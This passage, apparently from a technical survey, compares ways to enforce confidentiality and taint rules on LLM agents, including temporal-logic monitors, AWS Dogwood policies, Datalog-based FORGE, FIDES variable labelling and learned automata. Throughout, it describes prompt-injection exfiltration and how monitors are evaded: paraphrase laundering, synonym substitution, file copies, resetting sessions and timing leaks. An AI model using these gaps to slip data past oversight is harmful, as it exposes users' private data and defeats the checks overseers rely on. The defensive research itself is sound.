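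Rule A stands in for a more precise goal, that nobody outside should learn anything about the private data. The classic version of this goal is non-interference. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, some users hold high clearances and others hold low ones, and the high users' commands must not affect what the low users observe. For every possible run, there must be another possible run in which the high users issue no commands and the low users observe the same things. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs are possible.

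No monitor of single runs can check this. For example, an agent reads a private file that records whether a merger will go ahead, then posts in a public channel. One version of the agent posts "build passed" whatever the file contains. Another posts "build passed" if the merger is on and "build failed" if it is off. If the merger is on, both versions leave the same trace, a private read followed by a public post saying "build passed". Only the second version leaks the answer, but a monitor given only this trace must treat both alike.

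Clarkson and Schneider call policies of this kind hyperproperties, which are properties of the whole set of runs a system can produce. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express them either, because its formulas refer to one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) introduced logics that can compare several runs. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker showed in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions enforce more than Schneider's class. However, these monitors too observe only the current run.

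According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow in practice enforce a stronger policy that also rules out some harmless runs. Rule A does this for the merger file by stopping both versions of the agent. If the lists of sources and sinks are complete, nothing the agent posts can depend on the file, because it posts nothing after reading it. But the rule also blocks the harmless post about the build. Rule B doesn't guarantee that posts are independent of the file, because it lets both versions post if there has been no untrusted read.

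The theory does not limit how far back a rule can reach. The single bit in Rule A works just as well if ten thousand calls separate the read from the send. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on agents, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. For a taint rule, that is a limit of particular systems.

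### Whether practical policies fit

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how many of the rules that organisations want are safety properties, which matters if only safety properties are enforceable. Its tool has a small language with seven forms of rule, all within the safety fragment of temporal logic, the part that describes safety properties. A rule can ban an event, require one event to follow another (with or without a limit on the number of steps), require a chain of events, require one condition to hold until another occurs, or join two rules with "and" or "or". The tool compiles each rule to an automaton. The automaton for a ban has two states, and the one for a response within k steps has k + 2. For two joined rules, the number of states is the product of the sizes of their automata.

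Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, communication and software deployment, some of them based on data-protection law and industry standards. One requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. All 15 fitted the seven forms. The monitor processed about 247,000 events per second.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Xavier and colleagues acknowledge, the same team designed the language and wrote the policies, and was unlikely to propose a rule its grammar could not express. They also chose the policies so that every form would appear at least once. The policies fit the forms partly because of how the forms are defined. One policy requires approval after each deployment, and "approval must eventually follow" is not a safety property, for the same reason as the rule about deleting a file. In Agentproof the rule fails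 only if a second deployment happens before the approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval does not violate it.

Rule A is a safety property, but none of the seven forms expresses it directly. The nearest equivalent is a disjunction requiring that the run contain either no private reads or no public sends. Its automaton has four states and ignores order, so it would raise a false alarm on the harmless GitHub run, in which the comment came before the private read. A policy author could instead ban events tagged "send after private read", but then the program that attaches the tags would have to track the reads, which was meant to be the automaton's job. Past-time operators would solve the problem, but Xavier and colleagues leave them to future work.

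Agentproof can also check a rule before the agent runs, if the developer has laid out the workflow as a fixed graph of steps. It explores every reachable pair of a workflow step and an automaton state. If none of these pairs contains a violation, no run of that workflow can break the rule. The check can raise false alarms because it includes paths that would never occur in practice. It is more useful for a pipeline with fixed branches than for an agent that may call any tool at any time, because such an agent always has a possible path from a private read to a public send.

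### Learning the automaton from harmless runs

Rule A lists what the agent must not do and allows everything else. An automaton can instead allow only what the agent does in normal operation. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds such an automaton, called Praetor, from recorded runs that contain no attack.

Each state in Praetor combines the name of the current tool with the names of up to three tools called before it, so calls to the same tool can be different states if different calls preceded them. Praetor drops states with fewer than three observed transitions. Each remaining transition limits the call's arguments. A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5%. For text, Praetor converts the observed values into vectors that represent their meaning and requires a new value's vector to lie near their centre. Sensitive arguments can have a list of exact permitted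 values instead. At runtime, the monitor blocks any call for which the current state has no matching transition.

In Dang's example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. An injected instruction tells it to email an outside address immediately after reading the ticket. Praetor blocks that step because no harmless run contains it, even though no one has classified the ticket as private or the email as a sink.

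Dang tested Praetor on the Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents. Across five scenarios, an average of 5.6% of attacks succeeded. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, the rate was 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, a firewall that checks each call separately. Praetor also caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail and added 2.2 milliseconds to each call. Dang also generated 1,000 exfiltration attempts by splicing malicious calls into normal sequences. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence of tools, and the limits on text arguments stopped all of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 0% to 23.2%. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms, 18% of attempts got past the text limits, and Dang concludes that exact lists of permitted values must be the final defense.

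These results apply to agents with one narrow job and a small set of tools. Dang expects the number of states to grow and more harmless tasks to fail when the work is open-ended, as it is for most coding agents. He also assumes that the training runs are clean. If an attacker plants a leak in them, the automaton will permit that leak.

The larger problem for taint is that the states omit arguments and older calls. They contain only tool names, and the GitHub agent uses the same tool to read public and private repositories. If the training runs include both kinds of read, and comments that follow public reads, then reading contoso/core and commenting on a public issue matches a sequence of tool calls from training, and only the limits on the comment's text could still stop the leak. Once the agent has made four more calls after a private read, the state no longer includes that read, whereas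 the tainted state in Rule A lasts until something resets it.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also learns state machines from positive examples alone, and uses them to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop bad runs early. A model of usual behavior suits those tasks, but a confidentiality rule has to hold even when a sequence looks usual, so a learned automaton works better alongside a taint rule than in place of one. The monitor can run both and block any call that either rejects. The learned automaton may then catch a leak through a tool that nobody classified as a sink, but there will be more false alarms because a harmless run has to satisfy both.

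## Stating the rule in a policy language

The automaton for Rule A takes only a few lines of code, but a company with dozens of rules needs them in a form that its security staff can read and change without modifying the monitor. A policy language lets them write each rule as text, which a policy engine evaluates before every tool call. Policy languages differ in what a rule can refer to and in how much history the engine keeps.

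Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request separately and gives the same request the same answer whatever came before it, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. A Cedar rule can forbid all comments on public issues, but it cannot make the ban depend on an earlier read. In 2024, Invariant Labs published an early language for agents that could express this dependence. Its rules match patterns in a trace, such as one tool call followed by another.

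### Adding names and times to the formula

The temporal formula for Rule A mentions only two fixed kinds of event, private reads and public sends. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables, which can stand for any document or recipient, and time limits. An event becomes a predicate with arguments, such as read(d) for reading document d or send(r) for sending something to recipient r. The past-time part of the logic has these formulas:

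- a predicate p(t₁, …, tₙ) or a comparison of two terms, where each term is a variable or a constant
- ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and ∃x φ ("for some x, φ")
- Y[a,b] φ: φ held at the previous step, between a and b time units ago
- φ S[a,b] ψ: "φ since ψ"

The last formula is true at step i if ψ held at some step j ≤ i, between a and b time units ago, and φ has held at every step after j up to and including i. "Once" is a special case, because O[a,b] φ means "true S[a,b] φ". An operator without an interval applies as far back as the start of the run.

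The version of Rule A for lists of permitted readers now fits on one line:

G ∀r ∀d (send(r) ∧ O read(d) → may_read(r, d))

Whenever the agent sends something to a person r, that person must be allowed to read every document the agent has read so far. Since r can be anyone, the rule also covers a recipient who first appears at the end of the run.

Because may_read is outside the "once" in this formula, the monitor looks up the permission when the agent sends. If may_read were inside, next to read(d), the monitor would use the permissions from the time of the read, and someone who had lost access since then could still receive the data.

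A monitor for this rule has to store which documents the agent has read, so a fixed number of bits is no longer enough. A time limit reduces the storage because the monitor can discard reads older than the limit, but then the taint expires too. The logic also has no recursion, so a policy that catches uploads of copied files needs one condition for a direct copy, a longer one for a copy of a copy, and so on.

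### Rule A in Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose policies can refer to past events. InfoQ describes its core as a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. AWS supports Dogwood in AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a gateway sits between the agent and its tools. The policies apply to all tool traffic routed through the gateway, but not to anything the agent does by another route.

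A Dogwood rule permits or forbids a request by a principal (whoever makes the request), for an action (one tool), on a resource (here, the gateway). The gateway denies every request that no rule permits, and a forbid overrides any permit. Rule A might look like this (an illustration, not AWS's code):

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"GitHub___post_public_comment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"my-gateway"
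) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"GitHub___read_file"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.visibility: "private"
    }
};
```

"Formerly within" is the "once" operator with a time limit. The gateway blocks the comment if, in the last 24 hours, the reading tool returned a file marked private. The example assumes a separate tool for public comments, because an ordinary comment call doesn't include the repository's visibility. Rule B needs a second "formerly" condition for the untrusted read, joined to the first with "and".

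InfoQ's list of constraints that companies want includes one very close to Rule A: an agent should stop contacting outsiders after touching confidential data. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has no example of this. Its examples use banking tools, and the nearest one makes two actions mutually exclusive, so whichever comes first blocks the other. That takes two forbid rules, one for each order, but Rule A needs only one because a comment posted before the read is harmless.

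The gateway records up to three kinds of event for each tool:

- A *request* event contains the inputs of a call that the policies allowed.
- A *response* event contains the inputs and outputs of a call that succeeded.
- An *error* event contains the inputs of a call that the policies denied or that failed.

A rule refers to a past event's fields as `input.name` or `output.name` and to the current call's inputs as `context.input.name`, so it can compare values between calls. In one of AWS's examples, the agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The rule requires `output.accountId` from the lookup to equal `context.input.toAccount` in the transfer.

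The output fields are those the tool declares. Shi and colleagues found that most MCP tools don't declare the structure of their results, so a condition like output.visibility would often have nothing to refer to. The policy author would then have to classify the read by its inputs, for example by listing the names of the private repositories. Every temporal condition must also restrict the match to the current request's resource, so a rule on one gateway would not match a private read that went through another.

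The choice between request and response events is easy to get wrong. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, in which an agent starts three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has finished when the gateway checks them, whereas a rule that adds up requests stops the third.

Rule A has a similar weakness when it matches responses. AWS records a response shortly after the call completes and advises developers to wait for the record before making a call that depends on it. A late record would let the comment through under Rule A, whereas it would cause only an unnecessary refusal under a rule that permits something after an earlier success. Matching the request avoids the delay because the gateway records each request when authorising it. But a request has no outputs, so the rule again has to recognise private files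 by the call's inputs.

Dogwood can also count events and add up their values, so a rule can limit how many customer records an agent reads. A rule can combine a temporal condition with a check for sensitive text, such as account numbers. Adding that check to the rule in the illustration would weaken it, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. The gateway would then block only comments in which the check found sensitive text.

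### When the history is missing

Dogwood keeps a separate history for each session, which is a series of requests with the same session ID, supplied by the caller. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, requests without an ID fail if the engine has any temporal policy, but a caller who starts a new session also starts with an empty history. AWS warns that limits on the number of calls therefore apply only within a session and can't stop a determined caller.

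The same gap affects Rule A. If the application around the agent opens a new session but keeps the old conversation, the agent still has the private text, but the new session has no record that the agent read it. This can happen without an attacker. When an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and the next request in each one fails. If the application recovers by opening a new session and retrying, it removes the taint.

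Time has the same effect. AWS limits the window to 24 hours, so an agent that reads a private file on Monday morning is allowed to post a public comment on Tuesday afternoon, even in the same session.

The author can reverse the rule so that missing history blocks the comment. The next illustration adapts AWS's example of a precondition that must continue to hold:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"GitHub___post_public_comment",
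  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"my-gateway"
) when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"GitHub___read_file"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.visibility: "private"
  }
  since within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"App___start_conversation"::response{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The agent may comment only if a conversation started within the last 24 hours and no private read has happened since. The gateway therefore denies the comment if the session has no recorded start or if the start is more than 24 hours old. This design works only if no other rule permits public comments and the application records a start only for a new conversation. The agent must not be able to call the start tool itself, or an injected instruction could cause it to clear its own taint. The reversed rule still matches responses, so a late record remains a problem.

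The reversed form also makes approvals easier to write, because a second permit can allow an approved release. In the original form, a forbid would override that permit. AWS's example of a single-use approval permits an action if no such action has completed since the last approval. But two comments sent at the same moment would both pass that test, for the same reason that the three transfers did.

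Companies that want to run Dogwood outside AgentCore take on more of this work themselves. According to InfoQ, AWS says its published reference interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for authorisation in production. A production engine needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separation between customers' histories. AWS has since introduced a local Dogwood engine and Strands Box, a sandbox that uses the language to control agents.

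### Copies that the rule cannot follow

*Tether*, by a team mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, objects that monitors like Dogwood log events but keep no lasting labels on files, so a rule has to reconstruct the data's path from past calls. The paper therefore describes Dogwood as tracking data over only a bounded number of steps.

For example, an agent might copy keys.txt to a.txt and upload a.txt. A rule can catch this by looking for a past call that copied keys.txt to the uploaded file. If the agent then copies a.txt to b.txt and uploads b.txt, the rule must look for two past calls linked by the name a.txt. AWS allows three temporal operators per policy. If each copy takes one operator, a policy can't catch an upload that follows a fourth copy.

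An author who can accept more false alarms can avoid this by counting any call that names a private file, including one that copies it, as a private read. The gateway then blocks every public upload while the read stays in the window, however many copies the agent has made. It also blocks uploads of unrelated public files, which labels on individual files would allow.

That workaround needs the gateway to record the first access to the private file. The Tether team points out that event-history monitors miss flows that the surrounding software doesn't log. If an agent runs a script that opens keys.txt and copies it, the gateway may record only the name of the script.

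The team based its criticism on Dogwood's design and ran no direct comparison. It could not run Dogwood with Strands Box on its benchmarks because the sandbox uses a restricted built-in shell and does not support arbitrary Linux programs. AWS acknowledges only some of the drawbacks the team describes. InfoQ reports that AWS says events must be stored and evaluation can slow down as the log grows. AWS's documentation also describes the limits of sessions and windows, but it does not cover data copied between files.

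### Rules over a graph of events

Datalog, a language developed for database queries, supports recursion, which is needed to follow data through a chain of copies. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use it in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* for a monitor named FORGE (PCAS in an earlier version of the paper). FORGE represents a run as a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge means that one event may have influenced another.

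The edges represent three kinds of order. Each agent's events come one after another, a message comes before anything its recipient does after receiving it, and a tool call comes before its result. Events with no path between them count as independent.

Here is Rule A in this notation. The first two lines come from the paper, and the last is an illustration adapted from its rule:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
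HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), HasSecret(e').
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event has a secret if it is a sensitive input or if it depends on an event that has one. FORGE denies an external send that has a secret. The paper's rule also requires the send to depend on untrusted input, so it corresponds to Rule B.

Suppose one agent receives the contents of a sensitive file (event 1) and sends a summary to a second agent (event 2), which tries to email it to an outsider (event 3). The monitor has four facts: event 1 is a sensitive input, event 2 depends on event 1, event 3 depends on event 2, and event 3 is an external send. The first line marks event 1 as carrying a secret, and the second line passes the secret to event 2 and then to event 3. The third line denies the email. If ten more agents handled the summary on the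 way, the monitor would have more facts, but the three lines would stay the same.

The graph is most useful when several agents work together. If another agent only runs tests and posts "build passed", it can keep posting as long as nothing connects its work to the sensitive file, whereas a single automaton for the whole system would stop it. The advantage is much smaller with one agent, because all of its events come one after another. If each edge counts as a dependency, every email depends on every file the agent has already read, and FORGE gives the same verdict as the automaton for Rule A.

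The verdict also depends on the facts. Datalog treats a fact as false if the monitor doesn't have it and can't derive it. The monitor therefore blocks an action whose required approval is missing from the facts, whereas a missing dependency lets a secret leak. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the facts faithfully describe the relevant events and dependencies. If a shell command copies a file without producing an event, recursive rules can't recover the missing dependency.

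FORGE evaluates the rules with an existing Datalog engine, Soufflé, before each action runs. Evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, and for a fixed policy its running time grows polynomially with the number of facts. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as often with FORGE as with information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, but agents kept substantially more of their ability to complete tasks. The earlier PCAS version reported that compliance with policies on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93%. That result is evidence for enforcing a company's rules outside the model, but it doesn't measure how many leaks Rule A would stop.

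Data Flow Control, a proposal from Columbia University, starts from databases. A rule has four clauses. SOURCE and SINK name where data comes from and where it goes, CONSTRAINT gives the condition that the flow must satisfy, and ON FAIL gives the response if it doesn't. Rule A would have roughly this shape (an illustration that uses the real clause names and plain English for the rest):

```
SOURCE      files
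SINK        public comments
CONSTRAINT  every file used is public
ON FAIL     reject the comment
```

Databases suit this approach because a query specifies which tables it reads, so the system can work out which rows contributed to a result. Once the model has read the result and written its own text, the system can no longer trace that text to the rows behind it.

### Choosing a language

| Language | What a rule can mention | What the engine remembers | Main gap for Rule A |
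|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request | Nothing | Cannot refer to the earlier read |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Events, documents, recipients and times | Past events that can still affect a verdict | Needs a longer formula for each extra copy |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | Tool calls, their inputs and declared outputs | One session, up to 24 hours per condition | Loses the taint in a new session and has no file labels |
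| Datalog in FORGE | Events and their dependencies, plus facts such as user roles | A graph of the run | Misses a flow if a dependency is absent |
| Data Flow Control | Sources, sinks and conditions on the data | Which rows a result came from | Loses track when the model rewrites the data |

Dogwood is probably enough for one agent whose tools all sit behind a single gateway, provided the application ties each session to one conversation. Datalog is a better choice for several agents that exchange messages. If the verdict depends on which recipients may read which documents, the language needs variables for both, as well as access to current permissions. An agent with a shell needs labels on files, which Tether's policy language provides.

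A language with more memory can also be harder to check. Cedar has tools that reason about all possible requests, and InfoQ reports that they don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. A rule that needs no history, such as a complete ban on one tool, is better written in plain Cedar and kept in a policy set without temporal conditions, so that the tools still work on it.

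### From a written rule to a valid one

Many companies already have such rules in staff handbooks and security standards. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how to turn a rule described in ordinary words into Dogwood code. FORGE has a similar translator for Datalog. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), AWS Greenlight, a service in preview, uses a language model to draft policies from material that a team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and to find paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.

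The original sentence may allow several readings, and translating it into a policy language requires choosing one. "Do not share confidential files with outsiders" could become Rule A, Rule B or a check on each recipient's permissions. All three can be valid code, but they give different verdicts on the release notes and the sales figures.

A validator checks a rule against the grammar of the language and the published fields of the tools. It can catch a misspelt tool name or a field that doesn't exist. One of AWS's examples checks the "body" of a bank transfer for account numbers, but the transfer tool in the same document has no body field, only two accounts and an amount.

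A syntactically valid rule can still do something its owner doesn't want. AWS shows how to make an agent wait a minute between transfers by matching earlier responses. If the rule matches requests instead, each transfer counts as its own predecessor, and the gateway forbids transfers permanently. Another AWS example allows an agent to look up a balance only after it has requested a transfer, though most banks would want the opposite order.

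To check a rule's meaning, the owner needs runs that they already know it should block or allow. The GitHub attack, its harmless reordering, and the developer's release notes are good tests for Rule A. An owner who is surprised to see the release notes blocked probably wanted Rule B. Greenlight offers part of this check by showing which recorded calls a proposed change would block. Recordings of only ordinary work can reveal a rule that is too strict, but finding one that is too loose requires a recording of a leak.

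## Deciding how taint passes through the model

The monitor can record that an agent read a private file and later posted a comment. Between those two events, a language model took in the file's text and produced new text. Rule A assumes that everything the agent sends after the read may come from the file. A more precise policy needs a way to decide which of the model's outputs contain information from the file.

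Searching the comment for strings from the file catches only verbatim copies. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a log entry about a secret project called Titan. The entry "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" after one rewrite and "Improved login security" after another. A search for "Titan" fails after the first rewrite. Wu and Gong use the term "semantic laundering" for this loss of a label through rewriting.

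A message can also depend on a secret without containing any version of it. In the earlier merger example, the agent reads a private file, then posts "build passed" if the merger is on and "build failed" if it is off. This is called an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which the data itself moves. Implicit flows can also occur without a secret code, as when an agent reads a credit record and then picks one of two standard letters.

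A policy author can taint the whole session, label each value separately, or reconstruct the data's path after the run.

### Tainting the whole session

The simplest method gives the entire conversation one label. Costa and colleagues describe it as a basic planner, where the planner is the code that passes messages between the model and the tools. It works in four steps:

1. The conversation starts out trusted and public.
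2. When a tool returns a result, the planner combines the result's label with the conversation's label.
3. Everything the model writes inherits the conversation's label, including the choice of tool and each argument.
4. Before a tool runs, a policy engine checks these labels against the policy.

In the merger example, reading the file makes the conversation private. The request to post "build passed" inherits that label even though the words are innocuous, so the confidentiality check blocks it. The check also blocks "build failed", so the channel's readers learn nothing. Paraphrasing doesn't get past the check, because it never compares texts. However, it also prevents the agent from reporting on a real build.

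Blocking an action can leak information if outsiders can observe the block. Suppose the agent tries to post only when the merger is on, and the monitor writes each refusal to a public log. Anyone reading the log learns what the blocked post would have revealed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a subtler case, in which the user approves the exact text of a reply and an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a secret first. The monitor allows the injected call only if the secret equals the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two are equal, so an attacker who can time the message learns whether they match.

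Dongol also proves, with a proof assistant, what a session-wide restriction can guarantee against prompt injection. His agents follow a plan that a trusted component fixes before they read anything untrusted. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks when its user is free can meet this standard, although it would violate non-interference.

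The main theorem concerns a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Every plan with a fence is secure in this sense against an attacker who observes only the content and order of messages. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The fence has to come early. If the agent withdraws its sending tool after reading an untrusted email but before reading a secret, an injection can still send out private data that was in the agent's memory from the start.

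An agent with this fence can't reply to the email it has just read. The reference agent loses the same tool, so Dongol's criterion doesn't capture this loss of usefulness, which has to be measured separately. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call would pass.

### Counting blocked combinations of tools

A July 2026 study gives some idea of how restrictive session-wide labels are. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations that their system would refuse in a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. (The lead author, Chris Schneider of Microsoft AI, is not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) Each policy states, among other things, how sensitive the tool's data is (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether the tool can send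 data outside the organisation.

The agent requests its tools at the start of a session, and the system merges their policies. Blocking a pair means refusing to start a session that asks for both tools. The system has two modes:

- In **clearance mode**, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. An internal planning tool can't join a session with a confidential database, even if no data leaves the company.
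- In **taint mode**, tools at different levels can work together, and the session takes the highest level among them. The system still refuses to combine data above the public level with a tool that sends data outside.

| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
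| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates count every combination once, whether agents need it daily or never. The study ran no tasks, so the rates don't show how often tasks would fail. Some of the blocked combinations would allow the leaks that the policy is meant to prevent. In taint mode, each of the 51 blocked pairs includes a policy that can send data outside. The email policy accounts for 15 of these pairs because it conflicts with every other policy in the catalogue. A company whose agents only edit internal files might never notice the blocks, but one whose tasks all end with an email would find its agents useless.

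Schneider and colleagues say that the rates depend on how the catalogue spreads its policies over the four levels. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 rejected pairs were rejected because their levels differed, and 44 of those 91 pass in taint mode, which tolerates the difference. A catalogue with most of its tools at one level would have a much lower rejection rate under the same algorithm.

Taint mode at the start of a session is stricter than Rule A because it ignores the order of the calls and whether the agent ever opens anything private. A second phase labels the session by what the agent reads. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then employee salaries, and the system ends the session when the agent tries to upload to the cloud. The first phase's rules, however, would not have allowed the database and the upload tool in the same session. The second phase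 might work better alone, but Schneider and colleagues demonstrate it on only three scenarios.

The label can also be narrowed without hiding anything from the model. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that estimates which messages influenced a reply, then has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. The new reply needs only their labels. Because the model rewrites the reply, a wrong estimate lowers its quality but does not let in text from an omitted message. In the merger example, the file determines the message, so a good estimate would keep the file and its private label.

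### Labelling each value

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps sensitive values out of the conversation so that they don't taint it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack:

1. The model calls the email tool.
2. The result is less trusted than the conversation, so FIDES stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation. It does this field by field, and fields whose labels are no more restrictive than the conversation's stay visible.
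3. The model requests a Slack message to the colleague and gives the variable's name as the text.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the stored emails and checks the call. The choice of tool and the recipient are still trusted, while the text carries the emails' own label.

An instruction hidden in an email can't redirect the message, because the model that chooses the recipient never receives the email. The confidentiality check still applies to the message's text, so the colleague receiving it must be allowed to read the emails.

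If the user wants a summary instead, the planner passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable whose label combines the labels of the conversation and everything the quarantined model read. A summary such as "Improved login security" would therefore keep the label of the Titan log entry, regardless of its wording. An injection can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change where the summary goes.

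Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden data. If the user says "create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting", the planner can ask the quarantined model whether any of them does and see only a yes-or-no answer. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, because a yes or no carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

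The merger example can go four ways under this scheme:

- **The planner opens the variable with the file.** The conversation becomes private, and FIDES blocks the post, just as session-wide taint does.
- **The quarantined model writes the message.** The message is in a private variable, so the confidentiality check blocks it.
- **The planner asks for a yes or no and looks at the answer.** The answer is still private, but a policy that makes an exception for yes-or-no values would let the post through. One bit is too small for an injected instruction, but here it is the whole secret.
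- **The planner chooses between two public variables.** Suppose "build passed" and "build failed" came from separate fields of an untrusted public web page, so FIDES stored each in its own variable. After opening the merger file, the model requests a post and names one of them.

In the last case, the post gets through. FIDES replaces a variable's name with its content and the content's own label, which is public. The decision to make the call is labeled private, but the confidentiality policy checks only the label on the data being sent. A policy author can close this gap by also checking the call's confidentiality label.

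Costa and colleagues acknowledge that implicit flows can get through. Their guarantee is explicit secrecy, which requires any given sequence of steps to have the same public effects whatever the secret is. "Open the file, then post the first message" meets this requirement because the post is the same whatever the file contains. The secret affects only which sequence takes place, and explicit secrecy does not cover that. They argue that full non-interference would be too restrictive in practice, since it would essentially mean adopting Rule A, which forbids any public write after any tool call that may have read a secret.

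### FIDES on AgentDojo

To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. They gave each tool one of three policies:

- The **trusted-action policy** allows a call only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. It covers 21 of the 27 tools listed, including those that transfer money, share files and publish web pages.
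- The **permissive policy** allows a call if every recipient may read the data and the message contains no untrusted link. If that check fails, it still allows the call in a trusted conversation. It covers five tools, which send emails, send Slack messages (two tools), create calendar events and add text to files.
- The **restrictive policy** requires both permitted recipients and a trusted conversation. It covers only the tool that adds people to a calendar event.

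Most of these policies resemble Rule B, so they would not stop an agent from publishing a private document by mistake.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined and rejected them. The cases they excluded across the planners included calls the policy had blocked, actions it permitted, and injections that only changed some wording. They also labelled a field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels cover every place an attacker can write, which can't be assumed in a real deployment.

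Both planners completed far fewer tasks with enforcement on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Planner | Model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with policy | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
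| FIDES, with policy | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Basic, no policy | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Basic, with policy | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with policy | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The basic planner with a policy applies session-wide taint, so these figures measure its effect on task completion, which the counts of tool pairs do not. It roughly halved the completion rate. FIDES recovered some of the loss, and more with o1, which handled variables better. FIDES did worse on travel, where many tools were allowed to run even in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data gained little and made the work harder for the model.

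Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable under these policies, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against untrusted influence forbids. Other failures happened because the models mixed up variable names. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks this way.

In the experiment, FIDES kept a value out of the conversation only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would work if FIDES also hid confidential values.

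### Reconstructing the path afterwards

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool presented in *Ghost in the Agent*, waits until the run is over and then looks for evidence that a source affected a sink. It first builds a graph from the log, linking each source to the later calls it could have reached. For each of those calls, it compares the source's text with the call's arguments in up to four ways, starting with the cheapest:

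1. It searches for a random marker that it added to the source's text during the run.
2. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the similarity. The usual threshold is 0.60.
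4. It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.

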